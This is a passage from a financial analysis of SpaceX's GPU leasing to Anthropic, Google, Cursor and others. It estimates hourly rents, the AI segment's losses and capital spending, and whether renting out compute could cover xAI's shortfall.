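Prices within the same lease can also differ widely from the average. If Anthropic paid $2.35 an hour for each of the 200,000 Hoppers, they would cost $343 million a month. The other $907 million would then work out to about $9.94 an hour for each of the 125,000 Blackwells, fairly close to Google's price.

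Network quality may explain some of the remaining difference. Ludlow's sources described ageing network equipment at the original Colossus, which would make the site less valuable to a customer training a large model. The newer site had more uniform GPUs, so its owner could reasonably charge more.

Electricity costs too little to affect the rent much. Alderson estimated that 300 megawatts, roughly the original Colossus's consumption, would cost about $160 million a year at Tennessee's industrial prices. Spread over 220,000 GPUs, that is about 8 cents per GPU-hour. Fuel for SpaceX's own gas turbines would cost even less. Customers pay extra for a finished data centre that already has power, because building one and connecting it can take years.

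Contract length has a much larger effect. Nishball and colleagues' one-year price for a GB300 is 69% higher than their six-year price. An owner that signs a short contract charges more because it risks having to find another customer after newer GPUs have pushed prices down. SpaceX's leases run for about three years but let customers leave much sooner, which helps explain why their prices are closer to short-term rates, or above them.

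SemiAnalysis found that very large blocks of GPUs that are available soon rent at a premium, rather than at the bulk discount usual in most markets, and could cost up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt of power. It equated $3 per GPU-hour with about $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so $50 billion works out at about $12.50 per GPU-hour, just above Google's price.

Leading AI developers could afford such prices because they expected to earn even more from the GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI could each make over $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models on GB300s. That is about $25 per GPU-hour, more than twice what Google pays. The estimate depends on the two companies having enough customers to keep the GPUs busy.

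Before Anthropic leased Colossus, it was rationing its subscribers' use of Claude during the busiest hours. Alderson reported that the extra capacity let it remove those limits. A company short of GPUs loses sales every day it waits for more, so it can be worth paying well above the usual price to get them immediately.

Smaller customers were also short of GPUs. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few specialist rental companies still offering one-year contracts in July, and some wanted customers to pay the full price in advance. A rental company could then buy the GPUs without spending any of its own money.

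### Why these prices do not give Cursor's rent

Cursor could hardly have afforded Google's price. At $11.46 per GPU per hour, 20,000 GPUs would cost $167 million a month, which equals all of Cursor's revenue at its $2 billion annual rate. Even at $2.35, 90,000 GPUs would take 93% of its revenue. If Cursor paid cash, it must have rented a small number of GPUs, paid a low price or used money other than revenue.

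An hour on a GPU was worth less to Cursor in the short term than to Anthropic or Google, which had many customers waiting to use their models. Cursor mainly wanted to train models, which earn nothing until they are finished, and it then sold its Composer model cheaply. However, a better model might later save Cursor a lot in payments to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Cursor also agreed to its terms before SpaceX had leases with Anthropic or Google. Any rent Cursor paid was part of a larger exchange that included work, data and the option.

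Cursor may also have started with a small block of GPUs in April and used more as the joint training run grew. By the time that run needed the most GPUs, Cursor and xAI were building a model for both companies, so it would be hard to say which was renting from the other.

Reflection's deal is the closest comparison. Like Cursor, Reflection is a startup that wanted GPUs for training, and the $150 million a month it agreed to pay would rent tens of thousands of GB300s at market prices. Cursor might have paid something similar as an ordinary customer. But Reflection signed two months later, after Anthropic and Google had shown how much SpaceX could charge.

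The later leases are more useful for estimating what SpaceX gave up by providing GPUs to Cursor. At Anthropic's price, 30,000 GPUs would have earned about $115 million a month from another customer, or roughly $450 million between the April agreement and when the merger closed in August. SpaceX probably gave up less than that, because it did not have Anthropic as a customer for the first few weeks and might not have rented out every GPU.

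## Whether renting out GPUs could cover xAI's losses

Cursor alone could not have covered xAI's losses, even if it had paid SpaceX all of its revenue. Later leases brought in far more, and by the third quarter of 2026 they had helped move SpaceX's AI segment, which covers xAI's compute, Grok and X, from an operating loss to a small profit. But SpaceX was still spending several times as much on AI data centres and chips as it collected in rent.

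### Three ways to measure the shortfall

In 2025 the AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, meaning its running costs exceeded its revenue by that amount before interest and tax. Running costs include depreciation, which spreads the price of a lasting asset over the years a company expects to use it. Tunguz puts the segment's capital expenditure, or spending on such assets, at $12.7 billion that year.

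Suppose SpaceX buys $10 billion of GPUs and expects them to last five years. It pays the $10 billion upfront but deducts only $2 billion a year from profit as depreciation. Rent of $2 billion a year would offset the depreciation, but SpaceX would take five years to recover its cash.

These measures differed widely in 2025. The segment's adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation and some other items, was a loss of only $1.24 billion. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a free cash flow loss of $14 billion, which is close to the adjusted EBITDA loss plus capital expenditure. Rent of $1.24 billion would therefore have covered day-to-day costs, $6.4 billion would have eliminated the operating loss, and $14 billion would have stopped the segment from using up cash.

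The shortfall also changed quickly in 2026, as the segment's results show (in billions of dollars):

| | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating profit or loss | −6.36 | −2.47 | −1.26 | +0.43 |
| Capital expenditure | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

### The claim that half the GPUs could offset $10 billion

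A claim circulated in April that xAI could offset $10 billion a year in losses by renting out half its GPUs. The loss figure was about right. SpaceX's first-quarter accounts, published later, showed an operating loss of $2.47 billion for the AI segment, or $9.9 billion a year at that rate.

The income was less realistic. Many writers thought xAI had about 200,000 GPUs, so half would be 100,000. Each would have to earn:

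$10 billion ÷ (100,000 × 8,760) ≈ $11.40 an hour, every hour of the year.

An H100 rented for about $2.35 an hour in March. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would earn $2.1 billion a year, about a fifth of what the claim required. Google agreed to pay about $11.46 an hour per GPU in June, but probably for much newer GPUs than most of those 200,000.

The claim looks more reasonable with a better count of xAI's GPUs, 500,000. To bring in $10 billion a year, half of them would each need to rent for $4.57 an hour, and Anthropic agreed to pay more than that in May. xAI could have reached $10 billion this way, but only because it had more GPUs than many people thought and found tenants willing to pay well above the March price.

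### How many GPUs xAI would need to rent out

For any loss and any price, the calculation is:

GPUs needed = annual loss ÷ (8,760 × margin per GPU-hour)

The margin is the hourly rent minus the extra cost of serving the tenant. The table sets this extra cost to zero, so its figures are minimums. It uses the March price of an H100 and the average prices that Anthropic and Google agreed to pay.

| Amount to cover in a year | At $2.35 | At $5.27 | At $11.46 |
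|---|---|---|---|
| $1.24 billion (2025 loss before depreciation) | 60,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| $6.4 billion (2025 operating loss) | 311,000 | 139,000 | 64,000 |
| $9.9 billion (first-quarter operating loss × 4) | 481,000 | 214,000 | 99,000 |
| $14 billion (2025 free cash flow loss) | 680,000 | 303,000 | 139,000 |

At $2.35, xAI would have had to rent out about three-fifths of its GPUs to cover its 2025 operating loss. Renting out all of them would not have covered the cash shortfall.

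Extra costs matter most when the rent is low. If serving a tenant costs 25 cents per GPU-hour, the number of GPUs needed to cover $6.4 billion rises from 311,000 to 348,000 at a rent of $2.35, but only from 139,000 to 146,000 at $5.27. Unsold hours have a larger effect. If customers pay for only 80% of the hours, xAI needs 25% more GPUs at any price.

The formula also assumes that the GPUs would otherwise earn nothing. If xAI rented out GPUs that were serving paying Grok customers, it would have to subtract the lost sales from the rent.

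### What a rental to Cursor could cover

The table shows how much of the $6.4 billion operating loss Cursor's rent could cover in a year across the range consistent with Kay's report, again assuming no extra costs.

| GPUs | At $2.35 | At $5.27 | At $11.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6% | 14% | 31% |
| 50,000 | 16% | 36% | 78% |
| 90,000 | 29% | 65% | 141% |

The first column is the most realistic for April. The highest figures are impossible in practice because Cursor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, or 31% of the loss. At the first-quarter rate of loss, all of Cursor's revenue would have covered only 20% of it.

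A cash rental would still have helped with day-to-day costs. Renting out 60,000 GPUs at $2.35 would have covered the 2025 loss before depreciation. But by early 2026 that loss was running at twice the 2025 rate, and Cursor may have paid partly or entirely in work and data.

### Costs that the rent must meet

When SpaceX rents out a GPU it has already installed, its only added costs are electricity (about 8 cents an hour, on Alderson's estimate), repairs and some staff. Depreciation continues whether or not anyone uses the GPU, and it was already part of the $6.4 billion loss. So in April, renting out GPUs at almost any market rate would have reduced xAI's loss by nearly the full amount of the rent.

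Over several years, rent also has to pay for the GPUs and the data centre. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, estimated that SpaceX spends between $22.5 billion and $34.5 billion to build a gigawatt of capacity. The lower figure is SpaceX's planned AI spending for the fourth quarter divided by the capacity it hoped to add. The higher figure is all its AI capital expenditure up to September, $58.8 billion, divided by the 1.7 gigawatts it had installed. The higher figure overstates the cost because some of the money went on unfinished buildings and equipment.

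The estimate covers all of SpaceX's data centres. If Colossus II is typical of them, a gigawatt there costs a similar amount. The range is also plausible for the industry. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Goldman Sachs note that implies $30 billion per gigawatt for CoreWeave.

To turn this into an hourly cost, we need to know how much power each GPU uses. According to *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Google's 110,000 GB300s account for 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts each. Each GPU's share of the construction cost is then $45,000 to $69,000, which is $1.03 to $1.58 an hour if spread over five years, or $1.71 to $2.63 over three.

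A GB300 on a six-year contract rents for about $4.00 an hour. After subtracting depreciation over five years, the owner has $2.42 to $2.97 an hour left for electricity, staff, interest and profit. At Google's price, the owner has roughly $10 left.

CoreWeave's accounts help check these margins because renting out GPUs is its main business. In 2024 it had revenue of $1.9 billion and an adjusted EBITDA margin of 64%. After depreciation and other costs that adjusted EBITDA excludes, its operating margin was 17%. Its interest expense of $361 million was larger than its operating profit of $324 million.

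xAI would need $10 billion in rent to cover a $6.4 billion loss if its rentals had a 64% margin, and about $38 billion if they had a 17% margin. The first figure is a better guide for GPUs that xAI already had in April, since its reported loss included their depreciation. The second is closer to what xAI would need if it built new data centres to rent out at CoreWeave's prices.

Interest could also become a serious cost for SpaceX. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that the company's debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. At 6% interest, it would pay $21 billion a year, which operating profit excludes.

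### Results after the large leases began

Anthropic's lease started in May, so the second-quarter results included only part of its effect. SiliconANGLE reported that the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA turned positive, at $1.15 billion, while its operating loss fell to $1.26 billion. In the third quarter the segment made its first operating profit since joining SpaceX, about $430 million.

The table compares these results with the rent from the new leases, in billions of dollars. SpaceX has not published the third-quarter rent, so the table uses 虎嗅网's estimate.

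| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from the new leases | 0 | 1.6 | About 4.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.47 | −1.26 | +0.43 |
| Result without that rent | −2.47 | −2.86 | About −4.1 |

The third-quarter rent was much larger than the first-quarter loss, but costs had also risen. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that the segment's costs were $4.6 billion higher than a year earlier, mainly because SpaceX was building more compute infrastructure. The last row overstates the underlying loss, since SpaceX would have saved some money without tenants, though it would still have had to pay for most of the equipment.

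Rent alone was probably not enough to produce the profit. 虎嗅网 estimates that Grok's revenue rose from about $600 million to $1.9 billion in the third quarter, an increase three times as large as the segment's profit. Cursor added $608 million of revenue in the about six weeks after SpaceX bought it. Over the first nine months of 2026, the segment still had an operating loss of $3.3 billion.

SpaceX's cash position was much worse. Peers noted in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company burned $16 billion in the second quarter, twice its revenue. In the first half of the year, its operations generated $3.47 billion of cash and it spent $28.48 billion on capital assets, according to the investment platform INDmoney.

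In the third quarter, SpaceX's operations brought in $9.6 billion, but its capital expenditure was $19.6 billion, so it still used up about $10 billion. The AI segment accounted for $16.4 billion of the capital expenditure, and rent covered only about 27% of that. Cape Fear Advisors point out that a $5 billion increase in unpaid bills also improved the cash figures. In the first half, SpaceX had obtained another $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and similar financing, which it does not count as capital expenditure.

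This spending will add to future operating costs. The AI segment spent about $40 billion on capital expenditure from January to September. Spread over five years, that would mean $8 billion of depreciation a year, more than the segment's operating loss in 2025. The true figure may be lower because buildings last longer than GPUs, but SpaceX also expected to spend another $35 billion to $40 billion across the company in the fourth quarter. It had $89.9 billion of cash and securities at the end of September and planned to start raising more money in the first half of 2027.

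### Compute's share of SpaceX's revenue

Udinmwen and Faisal (2026) claim in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that rentals produced more than half of SpaceX's revenue. The claim goes back to a New York Times article published on 23 November. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary, the Times had attributed that share to the whole AI division.

虎嗅网 estimates that rent was $4.5 billion, or 31%, of SpaceX's $14.58 billion in third-quarter revenue, although the article's headline contains the same mistake. By November, Google was paying its full fee, which brought rent to at least $2.32 billion a month when added to the original fees from Anthropic and Reflection. If SpaceX's other revenue had stayed at its third-quarter level, rent would have been about 41% of the total.

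Rentals alone could exceed half of revenue in December. Anthropic had expanded its agreements with SpaceX several times by October. IT之家 reports that, according to its November prospectus, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expected in December. Payments from Google and Reflection would bring the total to $4.17 billion a month, or about 55% of revenue on the same assumption.

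That total excludes the $1.11 billion a month that the unnamed customer is due to start paying in December. The customer could be a separate company or Anthropic under one of its expanded agreements, so adding its fee might count the same rent twice.

### Few customers and short contracts

SpaceX depends heavily on Anthropic for this income. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all the rent from the new leases. If Anthropic had paid nothing in the third quarter, the AI segment would have lost about $3.3 billion instead of making a profit.

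The Primer Desk, a financial commentary site, objects that customers can end their contracts on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX cannot cancel the spending commitments it makes to serve them. Anthropic's expanded agreements give SpaceX a little more time, because neither company can give notice until the minimum periods end in January and March 2027. But a data centre takes years to depreciate, so if Anthropic leaves, SpaceX has to find new tenants or use the GPUs itself.

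High rents reduce this risk. SpaceX's management says that new capacity pays for itself in less than a year, and Google's lease shows how that could be true. Google has to pay for at least six months, or about $50,000 per GPU. Construction costs an estimated $45,000 to $69,000 per GPU, so SpaceX would recover most or all of that, not counting running costs, even if Google left as early as possible.

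At $4.00 an hour, a new GPU earns about $35,000 a year and would take between 15 months and two years to cover its construction cost, or longer if rents fell. SpaceX says that demand is several times supply and that even old H100s rent for more than they did when new. Those conditions may not last, especially if SpaceX and its competitors build as much as they plan to. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that meeting SpaceX's target of 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would cost at least $225 billion that year.

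The tenants also need customers of their own. Anthropic can pay $3.1 billion a month only while its customers or investors provide the money. The analyst Craig Moffett, quoted by EconoTimes, argued that businesses outside the technology industry ultimately have to pay for the AI boom. SpaceX's filing does not show how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses.

These objections apply more to the data centres SpaceX is still building than to the GPUs it had in April. SpaceX had already bought those GPUs, so renting them out would leave it better off than keeping them idle, even if a tenant left after three months.

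### Renting out GPUs or training Grok

SpaceX told investors before its share sale that it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic's lease. The Information reported that Musk was initially reluctant to rent out compute.

By August he was openly frustrated with how his engineers used it. IT之家, relaying the Times, reports that he briefly renamed a group chat with hundreds of them "Sell compute because we can't compete". He warned that wasting GPUs while the company was behind was a betrayal of the team. He also made some engineers justify their GPU use in weekly reports on their work.

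The Times reported in November that Musk had told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI development and that renting some of its compute to competitors would earn more than keeping it all for its own products. According to Faisal's summary, Musk said that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores. He added that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

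Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, called it paradoxical that SpaceX earns enormous revenue by supporting the companies it wants to beat. Morningstar was more favourable, arguing that Anthropic's lease proved the data centres were valuable whether or not Grok succeeded.

A rough calculation supports Musk's point about earnings. Anthropic's original lease brings in $15 billion a year for 480 megawatts, or about $31 per watt. Google pays about $50 per watt. In the third quarter, SpaceX averaged about 1.55 gigawatts of installed capacity, of which roughly 1 gigawatt was not leased out. Grok and Cursor together had about $2.5 billion in revenue that quarter, or $10 billion a year, which is $10 per watt of unleased capacity.

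This comparison is unfair to Grok in one respect. SpaceX uses much of its own capacity to train models that are not yet on sale, and a new model may earn money for a year or more after training ends. Using 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for 51 days, as in the earlier estimate for Cursor and xAI's larger model, would mean giving up about $1.4 billion of rent at Google's price, or about $645 million at Anthropic's average price. Training would be worth either sum if the model added $2 billion a year to Grok's profits, but not if few people used it.

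Musk is still trying to produce such a model. In September he said Grok 5 might be better than any other model, and 虎嗅网 reported that SpaceX planned to release it in December after training it at Colossus II. Grok 5 would have more than 6 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Grok 4.7. Running a model that large would also require GPUs, so if Grok 5 became popular, SpaceX would have to build more capacity or take some back from its tenants.
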